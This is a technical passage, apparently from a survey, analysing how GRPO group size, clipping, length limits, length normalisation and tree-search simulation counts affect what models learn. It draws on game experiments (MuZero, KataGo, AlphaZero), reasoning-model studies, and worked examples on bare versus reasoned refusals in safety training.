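If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts (p = 1%), the chance that a group contains it at least once is about 8% at G = 8 and 47% at G = 64. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the solution rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that at G = 8, 44% of groups would be uniform (all correct or all wrong). *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) studies a case closer to safety, coding agents that take excessive precautions. Only 301 of its 1,136 GRPO groups carried a signal. In one class of tasks, most groups contained no proportionate response, so training could not reinforce one.

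Whether a common reply is reinforced also depends on the other replies in its group. Suppose the model now gives a bare refusal 88% of the time, a reasoned reply 10% of the time and a harmful answer worth 0 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.608, so a bare refusal, at 0.6, is slightly worse than average. But in a group of seven bare refusals and one harmful answer, each refusal gets a positive advantage of about 0.4. At G = 8, about 7% of groups contain a harmful answer and no reasoned reply, and all of these reinforce the bare refusal. *CoRPO* (2025) points out more generally that, with graded rewards, a below-average reply gets a positive advantage whenever the rest of its group happens to be worse.

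### The same number of rollouts, grouped differently

Most of the apparent benefit of the larger group comes from using more rollouts, because comparing G = 8 with G = 64 on one prompt also compares 8 rollouts with 64. Suppose a developer divides 512 rollouts among prompts where the good reply has a probability of 1%. With 64 groups of 8, an average of 4.9 groups will be mixed, meaning that they contain both good replies and others. With 8 groups of 64, the average is 3.8. Either way, the expected number of good replies is about five.

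A more formal version of this objection concerns the plain policy gradient, which changes the log-probability of each reply in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts as the baseline, which makes the expected update the same for every group size G. Including the reply's own reward in the average, as GRPO does, multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, which shrinks it without changing its direction.

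Under this method the group size affects only the error of the update. With B prompts and G rollouts for each, the mean squared error is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the ideal update differs between prompts, and c₂ and c₃ measure variation between rollouts for the same prompt. When the total BG is fixed, a larger G reduces the last term but increases the first, because it leaves fewer prompts. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁), which is 8 if c₃ is 49 times c₁. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that, as G grows, the error for a given prompt approaches that of a method that knows the true average reward.

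The objection is correct for the plain policy gradient, but common training systems depart from it in several ways.

**Normalisation.** Take one prompt on which the good reply appears 1% of the time and another on which it appears half the time. The plain policy gradient changes the log-odds of the good reply in proportion to p(1 − p), so the first prompt gets 4% of the push that the second gets, whatever the group size. Once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the push from a group becomes √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick show. Averaging this over the possible values of k gives:

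| Group size (G) | Push on the 1% prompt, relative to the 50% prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 64 | 13% |
| Very large | 20% |

A larger group therefore makes GRPO give more weight to rare behaviours, even when the total number of rollouts is fixed. At G = 2, dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the direction of the update, because every mixed pair gets advantages of 1 and −1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of two can match groups of sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, and this may be part of the reason. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) instead reports gains from larger groups and attributes them mainly to having fewer uniform groups.

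GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops it from rewarding an increase in a token's probability beyond a set limit, typically 20%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, shows that this restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, which is no restriction. Suppose the first token decides whether a reply reasons or refuses, and the token that leads to reasoning starts at 1%. If the limit held exactly, that token would need at least 22 batches to reach 50%, however large its advantage. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which would cut this to 16. More rollouts per batch can't lower this minimum, so it matters how a developer divides a fixed number of rollouts into batches.

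**Discarding uniform groups.** *DAPO* also drops uniform groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, so dropping them leaves its average direction unchanged. But each update becomes larger, by a factor of 13 at G = 8 and 2.1 at G = 64 if every prompt has p = 1%. The number of rollouts per update is also no longer fixed.

Permanently removing questions has a larger effect. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026), a system for training search agents, drops a question from later rounds of GRPO once all five sampled attempts succeed. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being removed. With sixteen attempts, the chance would be 19%. If the same rule were applied to safety prompts with few attempts, it would remove many prompts that the model still gets wrong one time in ten.

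### What a length limit does to the ranking

So far every rollout has finished. Suppose now that the length limit cuts off 40% of the reasoned replies and none of the bare refusals, and that a cut-off reply scores zero. The average reward of a reasoned reply falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, below the 0.6 for a bare refusal. In general, if the system cuts off a fraction t of the longer replies, the shorter reply wins when

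t > 1 − (reward of the short reply / reward of the complete long reply)

In the example, the order flips when 25% of reasoned replies are cut off. If a complete reasoned reply were worth only 0.61, cutting off 2% would be enough. Scoring cut-off replies below zero also lowers the threshold. *DAPO*'s correctness reward gives −1 to a wrong answer, and if a cut-off reasoned reply also scored −1, the order would flip at 11%.

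Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write truncation as a reward function that gives a response the normal reward if it is within the length limit and the penalty for failure if it is longer. In this sense, two developers who use the same reward code with different length limits are optimising different rewards.

The loss also varies across prompts. Before training with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model in that study exceeded the limit in over 75% of its attempts at hard competition problems, compared with 15% on an easier set. If reasoned refusals exceeded the limit at those rates, their average reward would be 0.68 on the easy prompts and at most 0.20 on the hard ones. Assuming that ambiguous requests lead to longer reasoning, training would favour reasoning about clear requests and bare refusals of ambiguous ones,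 which is the reverse of what most developers would want.

Under a length limit, GRPO can train the model to reason more briefly or to stop reasoning. With 40% of reasoned replies cut off, the average reward across all replies is 0.588. Before division by the standard deviation, a complete reasoned reply has an advantage of 0.212, a cut-off one −0.588 and a bare refusal 0.012. Words that occur only in reasoned replies short enough to finish gain probability. The opening words that all reasoned replies share receive the average of those replies' advantages, −0.108, and lose probability. If the model can't predict the length of its reasoning at the start, it learns not to reason.

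With best-of-n, however, the same limit leaves complete reasoned replies ranked above refusals. Best-of-n still selects a complete reasoned reply whenever it finds one, and it never selects a cut-off reply over a refusal. Truncation only lowers the chance of finding a complete reasoned reply from 10% to 6% per rollout, so at n = 8 the reasoned reply's share of the data falls from 57% to 39%. The selected examples are all short enough to have finished within the limit.

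A developer can also leave cut-off replies out of the loss. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering and justifies it on the grounds that a sound line of reasoning should not be penalised for its length alone. Every remaining reasoned reply then earns 0.8, so training again favours reasoned replies. Bare refusals get a small negative advantage if the zeros from cut-off replies are also left out of the group average used as the baseline, which is then 0.6125, and a small positive advantage if the zeros stay in.

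If every reasoned reply exceeds the length limit, neither a penalty nor filtering can teach the model to produce one. The penalty makes those replies less likely, and filtering leaves them out of training. Filtering also removes any pressure to finish in time, so *DAPO* adds a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A reply of 18,432 tokens, for example, loses 0.5.

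### Depth limits, discounts and division by length

Other parts of a training system can also favour short replies and are easy to confuse with a length limit. The table applies each one to the phone example, where a bare refusal is 20 tokens long and a complete reasoned reply is 420.

| Mechanism | When training favours the bare refusal |
|---|---|
| Length limit, cut-off replies score 0 | More than 25% of reasoned replies run over |
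| Length limit, cut-off replies left out | Never, but replies that run over teach nothing |
| Depth limit with a value estimate | If 40% run over, when the estimate for them is below 0.3 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 per token | The reasoned reply is at least 288 tokens longer |
| Discount factor of 0.9999 per token | The reasoned reply is at least 2,877 tokens longer |

A tree search that reaches its depth limit can replace the missing ending with a value estimate, the network's prediction of the final reward. An accurate estimate would be 0.8, and the limit would then do no harm. But the network learned its estimates from earlier rollouts, and if those rarely finished, the estimates will be low for the same reason the truncated rewards were.

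A discount factor γ multiplies a reward by γ for every step before it arrives. Each additional token therefore shrinks the reward, even in a reply that finishes well within the length limit, whereas the limit has no effect until a reply crosses it. At γ = 0.999, counting only the discount from its 400 extra tokens, the reasoned reply's reward falls from 0.8 to about 0.54, below the refusal's 0.6. GRPO in its usual form has no discount and gives every token in a reply the same advantage.

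GRPO, however, divides each reply's contribution by the reply's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this creates a bias that depends on the sign of the advantage. Training favours brevity among replies that beat the group average, because shorter ones get a stronger push per token, but tolerates length among those below it, because longer ones get a weaker penalty per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account and attributes much of the growth in length to training on incorrect answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the bias should shorten replies if a model trains only on successes and lengthen them if it trains only on failures.

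The bias can change the style of refusals even when the reward treats two styles equally. Suppose a bare refusal of 20 tokens and an explained refusal of 100 tokens both earn 1, while harmful answers in the same group earn 0. Both refusals get the same advantage, but each token of the bare refusal is reinforced five times as strongly. Over many updates, this favours the bare refusal.

Dividing by length also weakens the per-token penalty most for cut-off replies, because they are the longest. With the lengths above and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the share of cut-off replies at which the opening words of the reasoned reply start to lose out rises from 25% to about 30%. The increase is small because the bare refusal's slight positive advantage is concentrated in only 20 tokens.

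Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments it substantially shortened incorrect answers. *DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but gives every token in the group equal weight, so a longer reply has more total influence. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that both are fixed rules of thumb and proposes learning the weights instead. The choice of length weighting often goes unnoticed. Liu, Chen and colleagues found division by length in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

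## Experiments in games: varying the search and watching the learned player

Games allow a fairly clean test of search settings because a researcher can change the simulation count or the depth limit and train a new player while the rules and the reward stay the same.

### Two uses of search in training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks. These were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes (Minipacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The usual simulation count ranged from 10 in Minipacman to 150 in Go.

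During training, MuZero uses search both to produce the training target at each position and to choose the moves, which determine the positions the network learns from. To separate the effects of these two uses, the researchers replaced the full search with a one-step search, or with the network's own policy, in different parts of the system. The scores below are medians over the eight tasks, on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero.

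| Variant | Search behind the training targets | Moves during training | Moves in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Learning only | Full | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| Data only | One step | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Learning and data | Full | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Full search | Full search | 100% |

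Each of the two uses of search during training added about 20 points to the one-step variant's score, and together they added about 44. Searching during the test added only another 10.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. In Sokoban, the data-only variant scored 0% and the learning-only variant 69%. In Minipacman, the data-only variant scored 105%, slightly more than full MuZero, and the learning-only variant 68%. The network trained with both benefits reached only 33% in Acrobot and 56% in Go when it played without search, so much of what search could find in those two tasks never became part of the policy.

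### Depth and simulation count

Hamrick and colleagues then varied the settings of the training search one at a time and tested the resulting networks without search. They first set the depth limit to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or removed it, while keeping the simulation count fixed. The depth limit made little difference in most tasks, and a limit of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

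Greater depth still helped in some tasks. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper search made the network worse. A rank correlation measures how consistently the score rises with depth, so even a small rise can produce 0.96 if it is steady. The standard of comparison in Go was also modest. Playing without search, the network trained without a depth limit won 40% of its games against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level. Full MuZero won 72%.

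A two-step search can work in a long game because the network's value estimate stands in for everything after the second step. A shallow search therefore depends heavily on the quality of that estimate.

The second setting was the planning depth, the number of steps for which the search chooses moves by PUCT before it switches to drawing them from the policy. Changing this depth had no detectable effect except in Go, where the evidence for an effect was weak. In most tasks it was enough to compare the first moves carefully and let the policy continue from each, which is close to sampling several independent continuations from each possible first move.

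The simulation count mattered much more. In all eight tasks, more simulations generally produced a stronger network, although in many tasks the score fell at the highest counts. In Ms. Pacman, the network learned well with only two simulations per move.

Rounding of visit counts can't explain this effect, because these experiments didn't train on visit counts. The training target was each option's prior multiplied by exp(Q/0.1), where Q is the value the search found, with the results rescaled to sum to 1. Options the search hadn't visited received a value of zero.

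In the phone example, this target gives the reasoned reply 45% once the search has tried both replies, regardless of the simulation count. If the search has tried only the bare refusal, the target gives the reasoned reply about 0.03%, far below its prior of 10%. A target built from values can therefore still depend strongly on the simulation count, because the count determines which options have a measured value.

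### When simulations are few

According to the earlier analysis, visit counts should make poor training targets when simulations are few. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* tests this on Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, by comparing standard MuZero with a version that replaces visit counts with the closed-form solution. Both versions did worse with 5 simulations per move than with 50, but at 5 the closed-form version learned faster and reached a much higher score than standard MuZero. With about 24 or more simulations, the two performed similarly.

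The closed-form version differed from MuZero in three ways, so Grill and colleagues also tested each change separately. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the closed-form solution as the training target. With 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came from using the solution to choose moves inside the tree. They attribute this to positions deeper in the tree getting few visits even when the root gets many.

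A similar pattern appeared in Cheetah Run, where the player controls six joints with five settings each, or 30 effective actions. The closed-form version did better with few simulations. With 50, it learned faster, but both versions finished at the same level. This comparison used only three training runs per setting, compared with eight in Ms. Pacman.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the number of actions, and the network still learned to play effectively. More simulations per move led to much better scores.

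Gumbel AlphaZero, described earlier, is another remedy for this problem. It matched the best existing results in Go, chess and Atari, and Danihelka and colleagues report that it improved significantly on earlier methods with few simulations. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) provide a separate comparison on five board games. They trained both methods with 32 simulations per move and the same total computation, then had each play a fixed opponent using a large search.

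| Game | Average number of legal moves | AlphaZero's win rate | Gumbel AlphaZero's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 7.5 | 31% | 67% |
| Othello | 8.0 | 51% | 47% |
| Gardner Chess | 9.5 | 64% | 70% |
| 9×9 Go | 42.3 | 7% | 37% |
| Hex | 90.6 | 8% | 47% |

In Go and Hex there were more legal moves than simulations, so the ordinary search had to leave many moves untried, and AlphaZero rarely won. But Gumbel AlphaZero still gained 36 points in Animal Shogi, which has few legal moves, so the number of moves can't be the only reason for the difference.

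### Keeping exploration out of the training target

A search must sometimes try moves that look bad, because some turn out to be good. AlphaZero trains its network on how often the search visited each move, so the network also learns to make some of the moves that turned out to be bad. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a way to reduce this problem in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself.

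KataGo, like AlphaZero, mixes random noise into the prior at the root, and the noise makes up a quarter of the result. Wu noticed that a good move found this way could still be lost. If its first evaluation was poor, the search didn't return to it. KataGo therefore requires a minimum number of visits to each root move that the search has already tried:

minimum visits = √(2 · P(a) · N)

P(a) is the prior after adding the noise, and N is the number of simulations so far. Because of the square root, the minimum grows more slowly than N, so forced visits make up a smaller share of the search as it gets longer.

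After the search, KataGo removes the surplus visits from the training target:

1. It finds the move with the most visits.
2. For every other move, it subtracts visits one by one, up to the forced minimum.
3. It stops before the move's PUCT score would reach the score of the most-visited move. The values stay fixed during this step.
4. It drops any move that has only one visit left.

Suppose a search runs 600 simulations on two moves. Move A has a prior of 95% and a value of 0.6. Move B has a value of 0.2, and noise has raised its prior to 5%. The formula forces 8 visits to B. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, PUCT alone would have visited B 3 times, so the program removes the other 5, which lowers B's share of the target from 1.3% to 0.5%. If the extra visits had shown B to be better than A, B's score would have stayed too high for the program to remove any of them.

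The difference is small for each move, but a full-size Go board has up to 361 possible moves. Wu compared two networks' learned policies on the same position. The network trained with forced visits and removal gave less probability to many bad moves near the edge of the board. This is unusually direct evidence that exploration can change a learned policy, because most experiments in games report only playing strength.

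Without forced visits and removal, KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu took out both together, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from better exploration and how much from cleaner targets. In informal tests, Wu also found that other search formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program play better, unless something like removal corrected the target.

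Forced visits would not solve every exploration problem described earlier, because they apply only to options that the search has tried at least once. In the phone example with 8 simulations, the search never reaches the reasoned reply, so forced visits would have no effect.

Another approach is to explore before the search begins. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out that the random moves AlphaZero makes early in its training games may distort its value estimates for the positions before them, because the final result partly reflects those moves. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from positions saved in earlier games or searches. Because the starting positions vary, there is less need for random moves afterwards.

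In 9×9 Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero after 300 rounds of training, and 64% to 67% after 900. Shorter games probably contributed to this, along with less random play. Because Go-Exploit starts games partway through, it completed about twice as many per round, which gave it more final results to learn from. Three of the four versions worked best in 9×9 Go with fewer random moves than AlphaZero but a higher exploration constant. In Connect Four, adding KataGo's forced visits and removal made Go-Exploit learn faster still.

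### More search per move or more updates

In their Ms. Pacman experiments, Grill and colleagues gave larger searches more computing power so that every version generated positions at the same speed. This design shows the benefit of more search, but not whether the same computation would have been more useful elsewhere.

Ota and colleagues instead fixed the total computation. They trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move (which they call rollouts) and measured computation in simulator evaluations, which count every use of the game's rules, including those inside the search. They then tested each network without search against a fixed opponent. In the table, the number of moves is the total simulator evaluations divided by the simulations per move.

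| Simulations per move | Moves searched with 800 million evaluations | Win rate at 800 million | Win rate at 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 million | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 200 million | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 100 million | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 50 million | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 25 million | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 12.5 million | 15% | 72% |

At 800 million evaluations, 8 simulations per move gave the best result. Using 64 based each move's target on more search but left an eighth as many moves to learn from, and so fewer updates to the network. Using 2 allowed many more updates, but the targets were too crude, because the visit counts could only give 100% to one move or 50% to each of two, out of about 42 legal moves on average. With 2 simulations, six times as much computation raised the win rate only to 18%.

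The best simulation count also changed with the total number of evaluations. From 3,200 million evaluations onwards, 16 simulations per move did better than 8, and the networks trained with 32 and 64 were catching up. A developer who tunes this setting in a short trial could therefore choose a value that is too low for the full run. On a full-size board, 16 simulations gave the most efficient learning among the four counts tested (4, 16, 64 and 256).

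These numbers are far below the 800 simulations that AlphaZero used. Wu cites informal research suggesting that about 800 is best for training the policy in Go. Differences in total computation may explain part of the disagreement, since the best number of simulations rose with total computation in the 9×9 experiment.

Another part of the explanation may be that the network's policy and value estimate need different amounts of search. Each searched move provides a target for the policy, but a whole game provides only one result for the value estimate. Short searches produce more games, which helps the value estimate, but their visit counts stay close to the prior and give the policy little to learn.

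KataGo handles this conflict by varying the search budget at random. At the start of its main run, it used a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and a fast search of 100 on the rest. It recorded only the full searches for training, and turned off noise and other exploration during fast searches. The average move used 225 simulations, so the program could play about 2.7 times as many moves as with full searches alone. Each recorded position took 900 simulations instead of 600, so the number of policy targets fell by a third. In Wu's tests, the program learned faster with this mixture than with fixed counts of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 600. Going back to a fixed count increased the training needed to reach the same strength by about 37%.

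Training can also produce good targets without any tree search. Ota and colleagues tested KLENT, which computes the target from the prior and the network's value estimates for every legal move. KLENT won 89% of its games after 800 million evaluations, while AlphaZero needed about 4,000 million to reach the same rate with its best setting. Ota and colleagues caution that AlphaZero may still be stronger when computation is plentiful.

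### From games to language models

Visit counts work the same way for sentences as for Go moves, so a language-model system that trains on visit shares could also learn from exploratory visits, including visits to harmful replies that the search tried and rejected. Systems that train on pairs of values avoid this problem. The trade-off under fixed computation also applies to language models, because more search on each prompt leaves fewer prompts or updates. The best settings and methods do not transfer in the same way. When Ota and colleagues applied GRPO to 9×9 Go, it won 1% of its games after 400 million evaluations, compared with 80% for KLENT.

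Games have the advantage of exact rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues list intelligent assistants among the applications where such planning can't be used directly because they lack exact rules or an accurate simulator. This is less of an obstacle within a single reply, since the result of adding a sentence to a text is fully predictable. However, the search can't predict the user's next message or what the user will do with the answer.

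Games also have short lists of legal moves. A language-model search with 16 simulations and four sampled continuations has four simulations per option, which would be ample by the standard of the Ms. Pacman experiments, but those options exclude every reply that the model did not sample.

A Go network chooses its move in one forward pass, no matter how deep the search was during training. These experiments therefore can't show whether deeper search in training makes a model reason for longer. They also usually measure playing strength, which wouldn't reveal a shift between two refusal styles that earn the same reward.

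A game ends in a true win or loss, and these results gradually correct the network's value estimates, but they can still be poor for moves that the policy rarely makes. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained MuZero players with a different search that ignored the prior and examined every option in turn. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the game's exact simulator. They attribute this to large errors in the estimated values of unlikely moves. A safety-training search for rare refusal styles relies on similar estimates for unlikely replies, and has no true final result to correct them.

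## Experiments on reasoning models: varying rollouts, tree search and token limits

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, whereas a Go network answers with a single move, so experiments on reasoning models can directly measure whether a training setting makes the model reason for longer. The studies in this section mostly count the tokens in the whole response, which is close to reasoning length when the final answer is short. Most train with GRPO and a reward that only checks whether the answer is correct, so researchers can vary the number of rollouts or the length limit without changing the reward function.

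### Larger groups

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. After the same number of prompts, models trained with groups of 32 had the lowest error rate on held-out problems. But a group of 32 uses about eight times as much computation per prompt as a group of 4. When they compared models trained with the same total computation, the best group size rose with the computation budget. Likewise, in 9×9 Go, the best number of simulations per move rose with total computation.

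*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models. The team compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and larger groups gave better results on mathematics and code after similar training times. However, they ran the groups of 16 on four times as many processors as the groups of 4, so the test doesn't show that extra rollouts are the best use of a fixed amount of hardware.

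Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the widest range of rollouts in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, which trained models to judge whether posts and accounts break a policy. On their first task, the score rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On their second, it rose from 0.53 with 8 rollouts to 0.63 with 32, then hardly changed. They interpret this as steady improvement followed by saturation. The drop at 128 may be chance, since they give no margin of error for these scores and trained on only a few hundred examples.

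Batch size may also explain part of the rise on the first task. In a separate experiment on that task, Liu and colleagues increased the number of samples per update from 128 to 1,024, and recall at 90% precision (the share of violations caught when nine in ten alarms are correct) rose from 0.18 to 0.81. If they kept the number of prompts per update fixed when they raised the group size from 8 to 64, the batch also grew eightfold. The rise could then come from more rollouts in total rather than from comparing more rollouts for each prompt.

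None of these three comparisons reports response length by group size, but Jin, Zhao and colleagues measured it in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarded it when the programs passed a set of tests, and compared groups of 8, 12 and 16.

| Training task | Group sizes | Result as the group grows | Response length |
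|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 to 32 | Fewer errors per prompt; best size depends on computation | Not reported by group size |
| Mathematics and code | 4 to 16 | Higher accuracy with more hardware | Not reported by group size |
| Content moderation | 8 to 128 | Large rise, then a fall, on one task; small rise on another | Not reported by group size |
| Code | 8 to 16 | Final accuracy between 15.3% and 15.6% | 5,300 to 5,800 tokens at every size |

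The code result is the only direct evidence here on how group size affects length under a correctness reward, and it shows almost no effect. But the experiment covered only a narrow range of group sizes and about 100 training steps, whereas He and colleagues ran one of theirs for 2,700.

The formula for mixed groups suggests why doubling the group size would make little difference to code. If a model solves a typical problem 15% of the time, 73% of groups of 8 and 93% of groups of 16 contain both successes and failures, so either size provides plenty of comparisons for training. A refusal style that appears in 1% of attempts would still be missing from most groups of either size.

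### Cases where the number of attempts could affect length

Jin and colleagues also tried rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words, without checking whether the program worked. With three of the four confidence rewards, training with groups of 16 ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, while training with groups of 8 and 12 ended with responses of 950 to 1,400 tokens. The researchers suggest that the strength of the training signal determines whether responses end up long or short.

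The evidence that group size has such a striking effect on length is inconsistent. According to their main results, responses in the runs with 16 rollouts shrank to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, and responses were also short in their temperature experiments, which used 16 rollouts too. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Choosing one rollout from several can create a more predictable link between search budget and length. The search agent built by Liang and colleagues looks up documents before it answers a question. After each round of GRPO, they sample five attempts per question and select the correct attempt with the fewest look-ups. A frozen copy of the model is given the queries from that attempt and acts as a teacher for the next stage of training. The GRPO reward counts only correct answers, but the selection rule also favours fewer look-ups, and this preference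 strengthens with more attempts to choose from. If correct attempts were equally likely to use one, two, three or four look-ups, a single correct attempt would use 2.5 on average, while the one with the fewest among five correct attempts would use about 1.3.

The number of times training reuses each rollout may also affect response length and accuracy. When Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch of rollouts instead of one, GRPO responses ended at around 3,600 tokens, about a third shorter than before, and accuracy rose to 17.7%. They report a particular clipping setting for this run, so the extra passes may not be the only cause. By contrast, He and colleagues found that reusing rollouts lowered accuracy on their tests because the policy settled too early on a narrow range of answers.

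### Exploration and the choice of problems

A larger group gives the model more chances to try something different, but it doesn't make individual attempts more varied. He and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. Entropy followed nearly the same course with groups of 4, 8 and 16.

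Sampling temperature had a much larger effect. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. At 1.0, the model started with more varied attempts and kept improving for longer.

The clipping limit, which caps how fast a token's probability can rise, also affected exploration. *DAPO* had raised it from 20% to 28% so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. When He and colleagues tried 28% in a run that made four updates from each batch, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. Limits of 25% and 26.5% worked better. He and colleagues did not report how temperature or the clipping limit affected response length.

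Rollouts can also determine which problems a model sees during training. Before training, He and colleagues had the model attempt every mathematics problem 16 times and every coding problem 8 times, and discarded the problems that it always or never solved. For their 7-billion-parameter model, this left 46% of the mathematics problems and 48% of the coding problems. Because the model made fewer attempts at each coding problem, the filter is more likely to discard coding problems that it sometimes gets wrong.

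The filter allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt, but the first stage of training for one of the models allowed only 8,000. A problem that took 20,000 tokens to solve could therefore pass the filter but yield no reward until a later stage raised the limit.

### Length limits that shorten answers

The cleanest test of a length limit comes from the study of length-based rewards by Liu and colleagues, discussed earlier. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning and trained it three times, changing only the limit. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. Answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong. They tested each model on four sets of mathematics problems, the hardest of which was AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students.

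| Length limit in training | Average length, all tests | Average accuracy | Length on AIME | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10,177 | 56.9% | 15,956 | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 4,465 | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 | 52.3% | 2,821 | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 2,481 | 19.2% |

Halving the token limit from 8,192 to 4,096 shortened the average response by 44%. The drop from the original model was much larger, but part of it may have causes other than the limit, because no run used a limit so high that almost no responses were cut off. The differences between the three trained models must come from the limit or from chance variation between runs.

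The trained models' responses stayed far below their token limits. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average response was 2,915 tokens. Responses also became shorter on MATH500, an easier set on which the original model had rarely reached the limit, with the average falling from 5,042 to 1,795 tokens. The model seems to have learned to reason more briefly in general, not just to stop before the cut-off.

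Accuracy fell mostly on hard problems. With the 4,096-token limit, it dropped by 9.7 percentage points on AIME and 6.2 on MATH500. The model's original accuracy was much lower on AIME, so the relative losses were further apart, at 34% on AIME and 7% on MATH500.

Liu and colleagues also describe ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit over three stages of training. Their own method keeps the limit at 16,384 tokens, which rarely cuts off a response, and adds a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers below a target length. In a later version, the target depends on the problem's difficulty and changes during training. That version and a close variant improved accuracy on AIME by 6.1 points while using 63% fewer tokens, so shorter reasoning need not reduce accuracy. The hard limit probably reduced accuracy because it gave long, promising work the same score as a mistake. However, the bonus changes the reward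 function, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a search setting.

### What happens to the answers that run over

He and colleagues studied how a token limit changes a model during training. At the start, an 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of the responses from their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and those responses received a reward of zero. Accuracy on the training problems then rose for 100 steps, but accuracy among the responses that finished fell sharply.

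They explain this by splitting the accuracy that training rewards into two factors:

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Suppose 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct. Overall accuracy is then 42%. If training raises the share that finish to 90% while their accuracy falls to 60%, overall accuracy rises to 54%. The model receives more reward even though its finished answers are worse on average. Part of that fall may occur only because more responses to harder problems now finish and are included in the average. After about 100 steps, the accuracy of finished responses began to recover slightly.

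He and colleagues then tested whether ignoring cut-off responses would give better results. The calculation below shows how each treatment affects an invented group of 16 rollouts, in which 7 finish with a correct answer, 3 finish with a wrong one and 6 exceed the token limit. Advantages are shown before division by the standard deviation, and the last column gives the outcome in their experiment.

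| Treatment of cut-off responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Total for the 10 that finish | Share cut off during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | +0.56 | −0.44 | −0.44 | +2.6 | Fell sharply |
| Count in the group average but not in the loss | +0.56 | −0.44 | 0 | +2.6 | Between the other two |
| Leave out of both | +0.30 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | Rose steadily |

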